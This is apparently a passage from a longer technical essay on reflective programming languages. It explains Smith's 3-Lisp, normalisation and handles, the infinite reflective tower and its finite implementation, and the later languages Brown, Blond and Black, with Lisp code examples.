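3-Lisp is only a weak test of either hypothesis. The representation hypothesis is about structures that people read as statements, whereas 3-Lisp's account of itself is a program, a set of instructions for evaluating expressions. A program's ability to reify and reinstall its environment shows that the mechanism works, but not that the environment amounts to knowledge. The mechanism would still work even if both hypotheses were false.

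### The limits of 3-Lisp

Smith made a similar distinction and said that 3-Lisp was not fully reflective. A 3-Lisp program can set x to 3 and test whether x is 3, but it cannot assert that x is 3. Nor can it assert anything about its own operation. Smith therefore called what 3-Lisp does "procedural reflection". The circuit-repair program would need more. Its designer wants to state in one language both that the power supply usually works and how the program should use that fact, and the program must then act on the second statement.

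Smith had been trying to build such a language before he turned to Lisp. He first had the idea in June 1976 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, when he tried to describe KRL, a language for representing knowledge, in KRL itself. He then spent most of the next five years on a design called MANTIQ. In February 1981 he chose Lisp as a smaller problem whose solution might help with the larger one. He reports that he had a working 3-Lisp within a few weeks. He spent the rest of the year explaining why it was designed the way it was.

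Smith also declined to claim that such systems mean anything by their symbols. He argues that a home computer that prints the address of a friend's farm in Scotland has not referred to Scotland, because the person reading the address supplies the reference. Inside the machine, a symbol must be causally linked to the structure it stands for, or reflection would have no effect, but it is still people outside the machine who call that link "reference".

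This last problem eventually displaced the original project. In *Computational Reflections*, a book manuscript with a foreword dated November 2024, Smith says that the repairs he made while developing 3-Lisp "did not go deep enough". They left confusions between sign and signified, between concrete and abstract, and between a model and what it models, which he finds throughout computer science, as far back as Alan Turing's founding paper. In 1984 he hoped to make reflection as well understood as recursion by basing it on a sound account of meaning. He now argues that the field has no such account and that "computation" is too unclear to be a basic category. He proposes instead a theory of active, physical systems whose states are about something.

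Smith gives the example of a computer that holds a program in one part of its memory and data in another. Changing either part is liable to change what the machine does, and Smith points out that nothing in the bits themselves marks one part as the program. People make that division when they interpret the machine. The line between a system and its description of itself seems to depend on interpretation in the same way.

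Henry Thompson, who wrote the foreword to Smith's manuscript, recalls that trying to describe KRL in KRL exposed inconsistencies in the language, which its designers then used in planning the next version. The later criticism of computer science follows the same pattern on a larger scale. It applies mainly to the embedded theory, because a designer who describes how a system works has to use the field's concepts, and the system will inherit any confusion in them. The causal connection is less affected, since a program can reify its environment, correct a value and continue regardless of which theory of meaning is right.

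## How does 3-Lisp run a program inside its own interpreter?

To build 3-Lisp, Smith first redesigned ordinary Lisp as 2-Lisp, which keeps expressions strictly separate from the things they stand for but has no reflection. He then wrote an interpreter for the language in the language itself, including one line that lets user programs run their own code inside that interpreter.

### What evaluation returns

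Smith objected that evaluation in ordinary Lisp confuses what an expression stands for with what the interpreter returns. The numeral `3` stands for the number three, an abstract object that no machine can return, so Lisp returns the numeral instead. The sum `(+ 1 2)` also stands for three, and Lisp again returns `3`. But `'x` stands for the symbol `x`, which is a structure inside the machine, so Lisp returns the symbol itself.

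Let Φ(s) be what an expression s stands for, and Ψ(s) what the interpreter returns for it. Ordinary Lisp then obeys a rule with two cases:

```
if Φ(s) is a structure inside the machine:   Ψ(s) = Φ(s)
otherwise:                                   Φ(Ψ(s)) = Φ(s)
```

When Lisp evaluates an expression, it returns the thing the expression stands for if it can, and otherwise returns an expression that stands for the same thing. The result alone therefore doesn't show what the original expression stood for. For example, `3` stands for a number and `'3` stands for a numeral, but both evaluate to `3`, which is why ordinary Lisp accepts `(+ 1 '2)`.

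Smith wanted a single rule for what to return. It could not be "return the thing itself", because a computer cannot return the actual number that `(+ 2 3)` stands for, just as it cannot return a physical object.

### Normalisation and handles

The 2-Lisp interpreter reduces each expression it receives to a standard form that stands for the same thing. Smith calls this process "normalisation" and the standard form "normal form". If Φ(s) is what an expression s stands for and Ψ(s) is the expression the interpreter returns, then Φ(Ψ(s)) = Φ(s) for every s, and Ψ(s) is in normal form.

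An expression in normal form means the same in every context, which excludes the variable `x`. Processing the expression has no side effects, which excludes a call that prints something. The expression also normalises to itself, which excludes `(+ 1 2)`. The lambda calculus has a simpler definition, under which an expression is in normal form when no rule can reduce it further. That definition would have been circular for Smith, because he wanted to use normal form to judge the interpreter's rules.

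A quoted expression is in normal form. Smith calls `'x` the handle of the symbol `x`. A handle is the normal-form name of a structure inside the machine, and every such structure, including a handle, has exactly one.

| Expression | Stands for | Ordinary Lisp returns | 2-Lisp returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(+ 1 2)` | the number three | `3` | `3` |
| `'3` | the numeral `3` | `3` | `'3` |
| `'x` | the symbol `x` | `x` | `'x` |
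| `''x` | the handle `'x` | `'x` | `''x` |
| `(car '(a b))` | the symbol `a` | `a` | `'a` |

2-Lisp also separates calls, written in parentheses, from sequences, written in square brackets. Ordinary Lisp writes both as lists. A call joins an operation to one sequence of arguments, so `(+ 1 2)` is short for `(+ . [1 2])`. If `v` stands for the sequence `[2 3]`, then `(+ . v)` gives 5. An ordinary Lisp needs `apply` to do this.

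Equality also becomes easier to explain. The test `(= [1 2 3] [1 2 3])` is true because both sides stand for the same mathematical sequence, but `(= '[1 2 3] '[1 2 3])` is false because the two handles name separate structures in the machine. Ordinary Lisps have two equality tests, `eq` and `equal`, and Smith thought the difference between them had never been properly explained.

Since the 2-Lisp interpreter never adds or removes a quote mark on its own, programs need operations that do. Smith writes them as arrows, written here as `up` and `down`. In the *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1984), `(up (+ 2 3))` returns `'5`, and `(down '4)` returns `4`. A quote mark before the sum would keep the text `(+ 2 3)`, whereas `up` normalises the sum first and then names the result. `(down 3)` causes an error because `3` stands for a number, which is not a structure in the machine.

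### The reflective processor

The reflective processor is the 3-Lisp program that describes how 3-Lisp runs. It resembles a meta-circular interpreter with an explicit continuation. These are its two main procedures, adapted from Smith's 1984 paper, with some names changed and the arrows spelled out:

```
(define normalise
  (lambda simple [e env cont]
    (cond [(normal e) (cont e)]
          [(atom e)   (cont (binding e env))]
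          [(rail e)   (normalise-rail e env cont)]
          [(pair e)   (reduce (car e) (cdr e) env cont)])))

(define reduce
  (lambda simple [op args env cont]
    (normalise op env
      (lambda simple [op!]
        (if (reflective op!)
            ((down (de-reflect op!)) args env cont)
            (normalise args env
              (lambda simple [args!]
                (if (primitive op!)
                    (cont (up ((down op!) . (down args!))))
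                    (normalise (body op!)
                               (bind (pattern op!) args!
                                     (environment op!))
                               cont)))))))))
```

The word `simple` marks an ordinary procedure. `normalise` takes an expression, an environment and a continuation, and sorts the expression into one of four kinds. If the expression is already in normal form, `normalise` passes it to the continuation unchanged. If it is a symbol (an "atom" in 3-Lisp), `normalise` looks it up. If it is a bracketed sequence (a "rail"), a helper called `normalise-rail` works through the elements from left to right. Anything else is a call, which `normalise` passes to `reduce`.

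`reduce` normalises the operation and binds `op!` to the result. The exclamation mark means that the name stands for a structure in normal form. Here it is a closure, which holds a procedure's parameters, body and defining environment. If the procedure is ordinary, `reduce` normalises the arguments. A user-defined procedure then runs much as it did in the earlier `evaluate`.

`reduce` uses `up` and `down` to run built-in operations. In the call `(+ x 3)`, with x standing for 4, `op!` comes to stand for the addition closure and `args!` for the structure `[4 3]`. `reduce` can't add with these directly, because the closure is not itself a function and the structure contains numerals rather than numbers. So it applies `down` to both, adds 4 and 3, and uses `up` to turn the answer back into a structure for the continuation.

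Des Rivières lists error handling, input and output, and the reclaiming of unused memory among the parts of the interpreter that this code does not show. The list was not fixed, since the 1984 manual gives `normalise` a fourth input, an escape procedure to call when something goes wrong.

### Calling a reflective procedure

The line that makes the language reflective is the one containing `de-reflect`. A reflective procedure is one that runs one level up, inside the interpreter of the program that called it, and receives that program's expression, environment and continuation. More exactly, 3-Lisp gives it the unprocessed arguments of the call, which are the part of the expression it doesn't already know. Smith's simplest example returns the number three by a roundabout route:

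```
(define three
  (lambda reflect [[] env cont]
    (cont '3)))
```

Des Rivières numbers the levels from the bottom, with the user's program at level 0 and the reflective processor that runs it at level 1. When the user types `(+ 11 (three))`, the following happens:

1. At level 1, `reduce` receives `+` and the arguments `[11 (three)]`. It finds that `+` is an ordinary procedure, so it has the arguments normalised.
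2. The numeral `11` needs no work. `normalise` then receives `(three)`, along with the level 0 environment and a continuation that will put the result after `11`, add the two and print the total.
3. Since `(three)` is a call, it goes to `reduce`, which looks up `three` and finds a closure marked `reflect`.
4. `reduce` removes the mark, so that the procedure will not reflect a second time, and calls the procedure directly. The parameters take the values of `args`, `env` and `cont`, which `reduce` already has.
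5. The body, `(cont '3)`, runs at level 1 as though it were part of the reflective processor. It passes the numeral `3` to the continuation.
6. The continuation completes the sequence `[11 3]`, and the addition goes ahead. The processor prints 14 and carries on with the level 0 program.

In this account, reifying the state takes no separate step, because the level 0 environment and continuation were already ordinary values at level 1. The call only gives user code access to them. Calling `cont` reinstalls the continuation, because the reflective processor has no other record of what level 0 should do next. If the body never calls `cont`, the rest of the level 0 program doesn't run. Smith defines `quit` this way, as a reflective procedure whose body is just `'quit!`.

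The same mechanism explains why `normalise` has only four cases and no special ones for `if` or `quote`. A 3-Lisp programmer can define both:

```
(define if
  (lambda reflect [[premise then else] env cont]
    (normalise premise env
      (lambda simple [premise!]
        (normalise (ef (down premise!) then else) env cont)))))

(define quote
  (lambda reflect [[arg] env cont]
    (cont (up arg))))
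```

The built-in `ef` processes both values before choosing one, which would be wrong for an `if` at level 0. This does no harm at level 1, because `then` and `else` stand only for pieces of the user's text there. `ef` picks one piece and `normalise` runs it. Users can even define `lambda` themselves. Smith prints a short definition of `lambda` that uses `lambda`, which he admits is circular, though he says a non-circular definition also exists.

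### Catch and throw

A programmer sometimes needs to abandon a nested computation and return to a marked point outside it. In many languages this takes a pair of built-in constructs called catch and throw. Smith writes them in 3-Lisp as a single user procedure:

```
(define scheme-catch
  (lambda reflect [[tag body] catch-env catch-cont]
    (normalise body
      (bind tag
            (up (lambda reflect [[answer] throw-env throw-cont]
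                  (normalise answer throw-env catch-cont)))
            catch-env)
      catch-cont)))
```

He tries it on a program that would otherwise divide by zero:

```
(let [[x 1]]
  (+ 2 (scheme-catch punt
         (* 3 (/ 4 (if (= x 1)
                       (punt 15)
                       (- x 1)))))))
```

The pattern `[tag body]` separates the two arguments in the call to `scheme-catch`. `tag` stands for the symbol `punt` and `body` for the multiplication, both still unprocessed. In `catch-env`, x is 1. `catch-cont` adds 2 to whatever it receives and prints the total.

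The body of `scheme-catch` makes one call to `normalise`, which runs the multiplication in a larger environment and sends the result to `catch-cont`. `bind` builds that environment by adding the name `punt` to `catch-env`. The value of `punt` is a new reflective procedure, and `up` is needed because a 3-Lisp environment holds structures, in this case the procedure's closure.

Since x is 1, the program reaches `(punt 15)` in the middle of the division. The new procedure runs at level 1 with `answer` standing for `15`. It normalises `15` and sends the result to `catch-cont`, which adds 2, so the program prints 17. The division and multiplication never happen because the procedure doesn't use `throw-cont`, which would divide 4 by the value, multiply by 3, add 2 and print. If x were 3, the program would not call `punt`, and the answer would be 8.

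`answer` still needs `throw-env`, because a program might call `(punt (* y 2))` where `y` has a value only at that point. Des Rivières gives nearly the same definition and names the unused continuation `junk`.

The program that uses `punt` never refers to a continuation. Without reflection, a programmer could get the same effect by writing every procedure to take a continuation and pass it on, but would have to decide to do this at the start. Smith points out that a 3-Lisp program can leave its continuation implicit and then make it explicit in the middle of a computation.

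A reflective procedure receives detailed information, but only of a limited kind. In the *3-LISP Reference Manual*, Smith and des Rivières (1983) complain that a procedure can identify a program's general method only by sifting through details of spelling and syntax. It also receives no account of the program's purpose. In the example, `throw-cont` records that a division comes next, but not that the programmer called `punt` to avoid dividing by zero.

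### The tower

The body of a reflective procedure is itself 3-Lisp code, so some interpreter must run it, and a program can inspect that interpreter's state in the same way. Another of Smith's examples tells whether a variable has a value:

```
(define bound
  (lambda reflect [[var] env cont]
    (cont (up (bound-in-env var env)))))
```

If a user types `(bound cont)` at level 0, it normally returns false, because ordinary programs have no variable called `cont`. The same call returns true in the body of `three`. That body runs at level 1, so `bound` runs at level 2 and receives the level 1 environment, which contains `cont`. If the body of `bound` then called another reflective procedure, that procedure would run at level 3.

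3-Lisp uses the same language at every level, so the interpreter at each level is just another program, run by the interpreter above it. No level is a natural place to stop, so the interpreters form an unending series, called a reflective tower, with the user's program at the bottom. Every interpreter has the same text, but each has its own environment and continuation. Des Rivières considers describing the interpreter in a different language, but then programs could not reflect on the code that describes it unless a third language described the second.

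Smith defines 3-Lisp through a series of languages that add one level of this tower at a time. In the first, which he calls 2-Lisp/1, the machine runs a meta-circular interpreter, which runs the user's program. In 2-Lisp/2, there are two copies of the interpreter, one running the other. 3-Lisp is the limit of this series as the number of copies grows without end, with the line for reflective procedures added to each copy. The language makes sense only if this limit exists.

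Shorter towers are common. A BASIC program may run on an interpreter written in machine code, which microcode runs in turn. These towers have a fixed height and a different language at each level, and a BASIC program can't put its own code into the level above.

In the *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1982), "God, or some functional equivalent" starts the infinite tower by starting the interpreter at the top, infinitely high up. The first expression that interpreter reads is an instruction to start reading expressions one level down, and so on to the bottom. When `reduce` reaches a built-in operation such as addition, it uses that same operation, which the level above must carry out, and the `reduce` at that level does the same. In this picture, every addition goes all the way up the tower and its result comes all the way down. A real implementation has to stop the climb after finitely many levels.

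Smith also asks whether all the levels run at once, or whether a single active process moves up a level when a program reflects and back down when it finishes reflecting. He finds the first view easier for thinking about processes and the second easier for thinking about programs. He doesn't choose between them because they predict the same behaviour.

### Did reflection need the reform?

Any reflective Lisp has to convert between levels. The commentary *3-lisp* gives the hypothetical example of adding an instruction to an ordinary Lisp interpreter that runs a piece of the user's program inside the interpreter. The instruction fails because the piece of program is only a list inside the interpreter. 3-Lisp converts between levels with `up` and `down`, and its interpreter never changes levels without them. But a language could provide such a conversion without giving up evaluation.

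Bawden (1988), in *Reification without Evaluation*, claims that anyone can build an infinite tower of interpreters with common sense and one simple trick, without redesigning quotation or choosing between evaluation and normalisation. Wand and Friedman's language Brown supports this claim in simple cases. Brown's `quote` needs no conversion, but the 3-Lisp version has to use `(cont (up arg))`, because without `up` the continuation would receive a bare symbol, which is not in normal form. For this definition, 3-Lisp's redesign only adds a conversion that the programmer has to remember.

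Processing a finished result a second time is harmless in 3-Lisp, which is especially helpful when a reflective procedure builds new code from values. Suppose a tracing tool receives the value of an expression, constructs a call to a procedure `show` with that value as its argument, and runs the call. If the value is the number 7, the tool runs `(show 7)` in both 3-Lisp and an ordinary Lisp. If the value is the symbol `x`, an ordinary Lisp gives the tool `x`, so it runs `(show x)` and displays the value of `x`, which is 4. To display the symbol itself, the programmer must add a quote mark, as McCarthy's `apply` does for its arguments. In 3-Lisp the value arrives as `'x`, so the tool runs `(show 'x)` and displays the symbol. Later reflective Lisps that kept evaluation lack this safeguard, so their programmers must quote such values themselves, which is easy to forget.

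Smith's larger reason for the reform was to judge an interpreter, not just describe it. He wanted to say that `(car '(a b))` gives the symbol `a` because the expression stands for `a`, not merely because someone defined `car` that way. He concedes that this rests on a claim about how programmers understand Lisp, which no formal theory or implementation can settle. In 1984 he had equations for what 2-Lisp expressions mean but had not yet worked them out for 3-Lisp, the language that needed them most.

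Reflection also weakens the guarantee that normalisation was supposed to give. Smith and des Rivières say that one can prove that the interpreter always returns an equivalent expression in normal form, except that a user may, through reflection, make it do otherwise. A one-line procedure is enough:

```
(define unfinished
  (lambda reflect [[] env cont]
    (cont '(+ 1 2))))
```

The call `(unfinished)` returns the expression `(+ 1 2)`, which is not in normal form, and normalising it again gives 3. The reflective processor passes on whatever it receives, so a 3-Lisp programmer who wants results to be safe to process twice has to make sure every reflective procedure returns an expression in normal form.

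## How can an infinite tower of interpreters run on a finite machine?

No machine can run infinitely many interpreters, and a tall finite tower would not give the same language as an infinite one, because programs could find the top. De Volder and Steyaert, in *Construction of the Reflective Tower Based on Open Implementations*, build a tower of two interpreters on top of Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and add a construct `climb` that exits from a chosen number of levels. A program at the bottom can climb two levels, but if it tries to climb three, it ends up in the underlying Scheme with the message `cannot-climb-further`. Each extra level also typically slows a program down by orders of magnitude.

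### Boring levels

Des Rivières and Smith solved the problem in 1984 by observing that above some finite level, every interpreter does only what the standard interpreter code prescribes. When a user types `(+ x 3)`, only the level 1 interpreter works on that expression. Every interpreter above it works on the text of `normalise`, `reduce` and their helper procedures. An implementer knows in advance what these interpreters will do, so the machine doesn't have to run them.

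The kernel is the part of its own code that an interpreter uses to run another copy of itself. A level is boring if it processes only kernel expressions. A program's degree of introspection, D, is the smallest number m such that every level above m is boring. Ordinary programs have D = 1. The program `(+ 11 (three))`, in which `three` is a reflective procedure with the body `(cont '3)`, has D = 2. That body is user code running at level 1, so level 2 has to process an expression outside the kernel.

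A program that kept reflecting at ever higher levels would have no finite D, and no machine could finish running it. Des Rivières and Smith compare such a program to a procedure that calls itself forever, which nobody expects an implementation to finish either. Each step in 3-Lisp raises D by at most one, so any program that finishes has used only finitely many levels.

Suppose a program G can run any program with D = 1. This is a modest assumption, because 3-Lisp without user-defined reflective procedures is a simple language much like Scheme. For a program with D = 2, G can run one copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter, which runs the program. For D = n, it takes n − 1 copies. Since D is rarely known beforehand, G could start with no copies and restart with one more each time it meets a reflective call it can't handle. It would have to record all input and output so that it could replay them after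 a restart without involving the user again.

### Shifting up and down

Restarting repeats work, and the extra copies of the interpreter keep slowing the program after it has stopped reflecting. Des Rivières and Smith's implementation avoids both problems. At a reflective call, it shifts up by constructing the state that one more interpreter would have had if it had been running from the beginning, and then continues from there. When the program returns to kernel code, the implementation shifts down and runs that code directly again.

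The implementation has the same structure as the 3-Lisp interpreter, with one additional input called the absorbed state. This is a finite list that stands for all the levels above the current one. It holds a continuation for each higher level that the implementation has already used and left, followed by a number n, which means that it has not yet needed level n or anything above it. The list is `[2]` when 3-Lisp starts, and the implementation does the work of level 1 directly. For `(+ 11 (three))`, it then proceeds as follows:

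1. It processes `+` and `11` and reaches `(three)`. The absorbed state is still `[2]`.
2. It finds that `three` is a reflective procedure from outside the kernel, so it shifts up. The list contains only the number 2, so the implementation makes a new continuation for level 2, which prints a result and reads the next expression. The absorbed state becomes `[3]`.
3. It now does the work of level 2, which means processing `(cont '3)` as level 1 code.
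4. It finds that `cont` stands for one of the interpreter's own continuations, the one that puts the result after `11`. The implementation can run this directly, so it shifts down and saves the level 2 continuation, c. The absorbed state becomes `[c 3]`.
5. Doing the work of level 1 again, it adds 11 and 3 and prints 14.

If the user then calls `three` again, the implementation shifts up by taking c off the list instead of making a new continuation.

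The implementation also shifts up when kernel code calls a continuation that the user wrote. It shifts down when a program calls `normalise` or one of the interpreter's continuations, but only if the arguments pass a check. For `normalise`, the expression must be a structure, the environment must be a well-formed list of names and values, and the continuation must be an ordinary procedure of one argument. If the check fails, the implementation stays at its current level and interprets the code of `normalise` one expression at a time.

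Des Rivières and Smith point out that ordinary Lisp systems already do something similar. These systems run compiled procedures directly, switch to the interpreter for an uncompiled procedure, and switch back when that procedure calls a compiled one. The interpreter's machine code is the compiled version of `eval`.

### Why one continuation is enough

An interpreter's state consists of an expression, an environment and a continuation, but shifting up constructs only a continuation. This works because the implementation enters the higher interpreter when it is about to run a procedure's body. That body is the expression, and the environment is the one stored in the procedure's closure, extended with the arguments.

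The continuation is predictable because of how the kernel procedures call one another. In `(f (g x))`, the interpreter must store the pending call to `f` while it runs `g`. It stores nothing extra for the call to `f`, because the result of that call is the result of the whole expression. This is a tail call, and in 3-Lisp it doesn't lengthen the continuation. `normalise`, `reduce` and the other main procedures of the interpreter always call one another by tail calls, so while the level 2 interpreter runs this code, it has the same continuation at every such call, namely the one that level 2 started with.

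User code that has run at a higher level can upset this by leaving work for later, which des Rivières and Smith call a "time bomb". For example, a reflective procedure could contain `(show (normalise exp env cont))`, which runs `show` when the level below ends. The implementation therefore saves the continuation every time it shifts down. The saved continuation has no effect until the level below returns a result instead of passing it to its own continuation. Kernel code never does this without a procedure from outside the kernel, such as `quit`, and the implementation shifts up for every call to such a procedure.

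This argument makes the method look easier to get right than it was. The implementation in des Rivières's February 1984 summary could shift down only on calls to `normalise`. According to a note in the June draft, the code did not run properly until it also shifted down on the interpreter's continuations, as in step 4, and handled many small helper procedures directly. The draft also assumes, reasonably but without proof, that all the higher levels would have been boring up to the moment of a shift.

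### The metacontinuation

Wand and Friedman wanted a mathematical description of the tower that did not rely on reflection. Smith's description is a program in a reflective language, so it helps only readers who already understand such languages. Wand and Friedman found the existing non-reflective descriptions "extremely operational". Their 1984 model had no tower and only one place to keep a continuation. When a program called a reified continuation, the model discarded the current one.

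The new model gives the interpreter a fourth input, the metacontinuation, which represents the stored state of all the interpreters above. It works like a list of continuations, with the nearest interpreter's first. The operation `meta-cons` puts a continuation k on the front of a metacontinuation m. Wand and Friedman represent the resulting list as a function. Let θ be a piece of suspended work that needs a continuation and a metacontinuation before it can run. The function takes θ and supplies both:

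```
meta-cons(k, m)(θ) = θ(k, m)
```

If k0 is the loop that reads an expression, evaluates it and prints the result, this equation defines the whole tower:

```
tower = meta-cons(k0, tower)
```

Adding one more interpreter at the bottom of an infinite tower leaves it unchanged, so the tower is a fixed point of that operation. A machine can't store the tower as an ordinary list, but it can store a function that produces each level when the program needs it. In the working code, `tower(n)` is `meta-cons(loop(n), tower(n+1))`, where `n` lets each loop print its own number.

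Two operations move between levels. Shifting up passes suspended work to the interpreter above, which runs it with its own continuation. Shifting down puts the current continuation k on the metacontinuation and starts new work d at the level below:

```
shift-up(θ)(m)      = m(θ)
shift-down(d)(k, m) = d(meta-cons(k, m))
```

Substituting these definitions into each other shows that the operations are inverses:

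```
shift-down(shift-up(θ))(k, m) = shift-up(θ)(meta-cons(k, m))
                              = meta-cons(k, m)(θ)
                              = θ(k, m)

shift-up(shift-down(d))(meta-cons(k, m)) = shift-down(d)(k, m)

= d(meta-cons(k, m))
```

Reifying and reinstalling fit the same pattern. Let run(e, r, k, m) be the outcome of evaluating e in environment r, with continuation k and metacontinuation m. Let f be a reflective procedure with parameters `exp`, `env` and `cont`, and let r0 be the environment in which the program defined it. Then:

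```
Reify:
run((f e1 ... en), r, k, meta-cons(k', m'))
  = run(body of f,
        r0 with exp = (e1 ... en), env = value(r), cont = value(k),
        k', m')

Reinstall:
run((meaning a b c), r, k, m)
  = run(A, state(B), state(C), meta-cons(k, m))
```

A, B and C are the values of `a`, `b` and `c`. The function `value` packages part of the interpreter's state for the program to use, and `state` converts it back. Reifying takes a continuation off the metacontinuation, and reinstalling puts one on. In the 1984 model, k' was arbitrary, because nothing specified where the result should go if the body of f finished without reinstalling anything.

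### Up and down in Brown

Wand and Friedman's new model defines the language Brown, in which `quote` is a reflective procedure with the body `(k (first exp))`. When Brown evaluates `(quote foo)`, that body runs in the interpreter above, with that interpreter's continuation, k'. The body then calls `k`, and because calling a reified continuation shifts down a level, Brown puts k' back on the metacontinuation and passes `foo` to the original continuation. This leaves the tower as it was before `quote` was called.

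A procedure that never calls `k` has a different effect:

```
(set! exit
  (lambda (x)
    ((make-reifier (lambda (exp env k) x)))))
```

The inner procedure discards `k` and returns x, so x goes to k', which at first is the loop of the interpreter above. Brown numbers its interpreters from 0, so its interpreter 0 corresponds to the one at level 1 in 3-Lisp. In the following session, `->` comes before what the user types and `::` before what an interpreter prints:

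```
0-> (exit 'foo)
1:: foo
1-> (exit 'bar)
2:: bar
2-> (exit 'baz)
3:: baz
```

Each exit ends the current interpreter and passes its value to the next one up, and the tower function produces a new level each time. The user defined `exit` only once, but it works at every level because all of Brown's interpreters share one global environment. The user can go down again with `openloop`, which starts a new loop below the current one. Exiting the new loop returns to the loop that created it.

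### A continuation that leaves work behind

Scheme has an operation called `call/cc`, short for "call with current continuation", which gives a procedure the current continuation to use like any other value. Brown programmers can define it themselves:

```
(set! call/cc
  (lambda (f)
    ((make-reifier (lambda (exp env k) (k (f k)))))))
```

Des Rivières suggested an example to Wand and Friedman that shows how the tower changes its behaviour:

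```
0-> (call/cc (lambda (k) (cons (k '2) (k '3))))
0:: 2
0-> (exit 'foo)
0:: 3
0-> (exit 'bar)
0:: (foo . bar)
```

In Brown, interpreter 1 evaluates the `cons`, while `k` is the loop of interpreter 0. The call `(k '2)` saves the unfinished `cons` on the metacontinuation and restarts interpreter 0's loop, which prints 2. In ordinary Scheme, the same call would abandon the `cons` for good. When the user exits with `foo`, that value becomes the first element of the `cons` rather than going to interpreter 1's loop. Evaluating the second element calls `(k '3)`, which restarts interpreter 0's loop again, and the second exit supplies `bar`. The outer call to `k` in the definition then sends the completed pair to interpreter 0, whose loop starts for the third time.

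If the last line of the definition used `(f k)` instead of `(k (f k))`, the pair would go to the loop of interpreter 1, and the last line of the session would be `1:: (foo . bar)`. Wand and Friedman acknowledge that some of their choices about which level should run a reified object are arbitrary, and that the reasons for them need more study.

*Intensions and Extensions in a Reflective Tower* (Danvy and Malmkjær, 1988) makes one of these choices explicit in a language called Blond. Blond has "pushy" continuations, which push the current level onto the tower as Brown's do, and "jumpy" ones, which replace the current level. With a jumpy continuation, the example would still print 2, but the `cons` would be lost, so nothing would later combine `foo` and `bar`. Jumpy continuations are closer to what Scheme programmers expect, but pushy ones preserve unfinished work at the higher level. Like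 Wand and Friedman's model, the Blond program simulates the tower without using reflection.

### What stays fixed

Programs in these languages can access the interpreter's state, and their reflective procedures act like new lines added to the interpreter, while its existing lines stay the same. Wand and Friedman show that a Brown program can define even `lambda` as a reflective procedure, given a few built-in functions, so the language needs no built-in special forms.

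Wand and Friedman deliberately kept the text of Brown's interpreter out of reach of its programs. A 3-Lisp program can discover essentially all of its interpreter's text, so any change to the interpreter, even renaming a variable, produces a different language. Brown largely avoids this problem, although a program can still use a trick to find the names of three internal parameters. A Brown program also cannot reify the metacontinuation. Wand and Friedman considered removing the metacontinuation and having each interpreter call the one below as an ordinary subroutine. But the equation for the tower would not define a working tower, because its solution in the standard models of the lambda calculus is the value that represents a computation with no result.

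De Volder and Steyaert conclude that it is misleading, and perhaps wrong, to call the interpreter's code a causally connected description of the system. If it were, changing the code would also change how that code itself runs. In the implementations they knew, an extension affected the user's program and the code of the extensions, but never the core interpreter. Their objection to treating the code as the self-description is fair, but it doesn't affect the connection to the interpreter's state.

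Level-shifting also depends on the core staying fixed. The implementation can skip the higher levels because they would run the standard code. If a program could change `reduce` at every level at once, no level would be boring. Later languages relaxed this restriction one level at a time, as in Black, where programs can access and modify each level of the tower.

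## Can a program rewrite its evaluator, and what does that cost?

Black is a reflective dialect of Scheme that lets programs change their interpreter, which the languages Brown and Blond keep fixed. In *Duplication and Partial Evaluation*, Asai, Matsuoka and Yonezawa (1996) divide Black's interpreter into more than a dozen named procedures that a running program can redefine. This makes programs slower and makes it harder to predict what a piece of code will do.

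### Counting lookups

The main procedure of Black's interpreter, `base-eval`, handles each expression according to its kind, much as `evaluate` did earlier. It passes symbols to `eval-var`, conditionals to `eval-if` and calls to `eval-application`. Each procedure takes an expression, an environment and a continuation. `exec-at-metalevel` runs code one level up, where the interpreter's procedures are ordinary variables that `set!` can change.

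Suppose a programmer wants to know how often a program looks up a variable:

```
(exec-at-metalevel
  (begin
    (define counter 0)
    (define old-eval-var eval-var)
    (set! eval-var
      (lambda (exp env cont)
        (set! counter (+ counter 1))
        (old-eval-var exp env cont)))))
```

This code saves the standard procedure under a new name, then replaces it with one that adds 1 to a counter before calling the standard one. Back at level 0, with `x` equal to 4, the user types `(+ x 3)` and gets 7, as before. But the unchanged expression now has a side effect. `(exec-at-metalevel counter)` gives 2, because the interpreter looked up `+` and `x`.

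The new procedure doesn't count lookups of its own variables, such as `counter`. The procedure runs at level 1, so the level 2 interpreter looks up those variables, using its own standard `eval-var`. If every level shared one `eval-var`, looking up `counter` would call the new procedure, which would look up `counter` again, and so on forever. Black avoids this by giving each level a separate global environment. 3-Lisp has one global environment for all levels, so a 3-Lisp program can't replace an evaluator procedure at just one level.

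### A faulty evaluator

Suppose the programmer misspells a name and writes `(set! counter (+ countr 1))`. Black accepts the definition without complaint. Following Black's published code, this is what happens when the user next types `(+ x 3)`:

1. The level 1 interpreter calls the new `eval-var` to look up `+`.
2. The level 2 interpreter, which is running the new procedure, finds no value for `countr`. An error in Black ends the level where it occurs, so level 1 stops and the user is left at level 2 with an error message.
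3. Black has saved the continuation of level 1 under the name `old-cont`. The user types `(old-cont 0)`, which supplies 0 as the value of `countr`, and the lookup of `+` goes ahead.
4. The same error occurs for `x`. The user types `(old-cont 0)` again, and level 0 prints 7.
5. The user types `(exec-at-metalevel (set! eval-var old-eval-var))`, which restores the standard procedure.

The repair works because it contains no level 0 variables, so it doesn't depend on the broken procedure. Other mistakes cannot be undone. If the programmer replaced `base-eval` with a procedure that always passes 0 to the continuation, level 0 would return 0 for everything the user typed, including any further `exec-at-metalevel` expression.

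A fault may also produce wrong answers without any error. Amin and Rompf's *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (2018) gives an example in Purple, their variant of Black. They install an `eval-var` that always returns 0 for the variable `n`, so typing `n` after `(define n 1)` gives 0. To undo the fault, they add an `undo!` command by changing level 2 so that it records the old value of a level 1 variable whenever `set!` changes it. The command restores the standard `eval-var`, and `n` is 1 again, but the programmer has to notice the fault first.

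### The cost of each level

Interpretation slows a program down, and when one interpreter runs another, the slowdowns multiply. Suppose an interpreter takes 30 steps to carry out one step of the program it runs, and the machine does a billion steps a second. A program of a million steps takes 0.001 seconds when the machine runs it directly, 0.03 seconds under one interpreter, 0.9 seconds under two and 27 seconds under three. In general, if each interpreter takes k steps for every step it carries out, n interpreters make the program kⁿ times slower.

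Demers and Malenfant (1995) observe in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming* that it is much easier to give a program efficient access to its own code and data than to its interpreter. This difficulty is a particular problem for languages like Black.

Asai and colleagues considered and rejected two simple ways to implement Black. The first follows the definition exactly. Once a program used `exec-at-metalevel`, the machine would start running the level 1 interpreter as interpreted code, and the program would have two interpreters under it from then on, even if it had changed only one procedure. The second runs the standard interpreter as machine code at every level. This is fast, but redefining `eval-var` would have no effect, because the machine would keep running its own copy.

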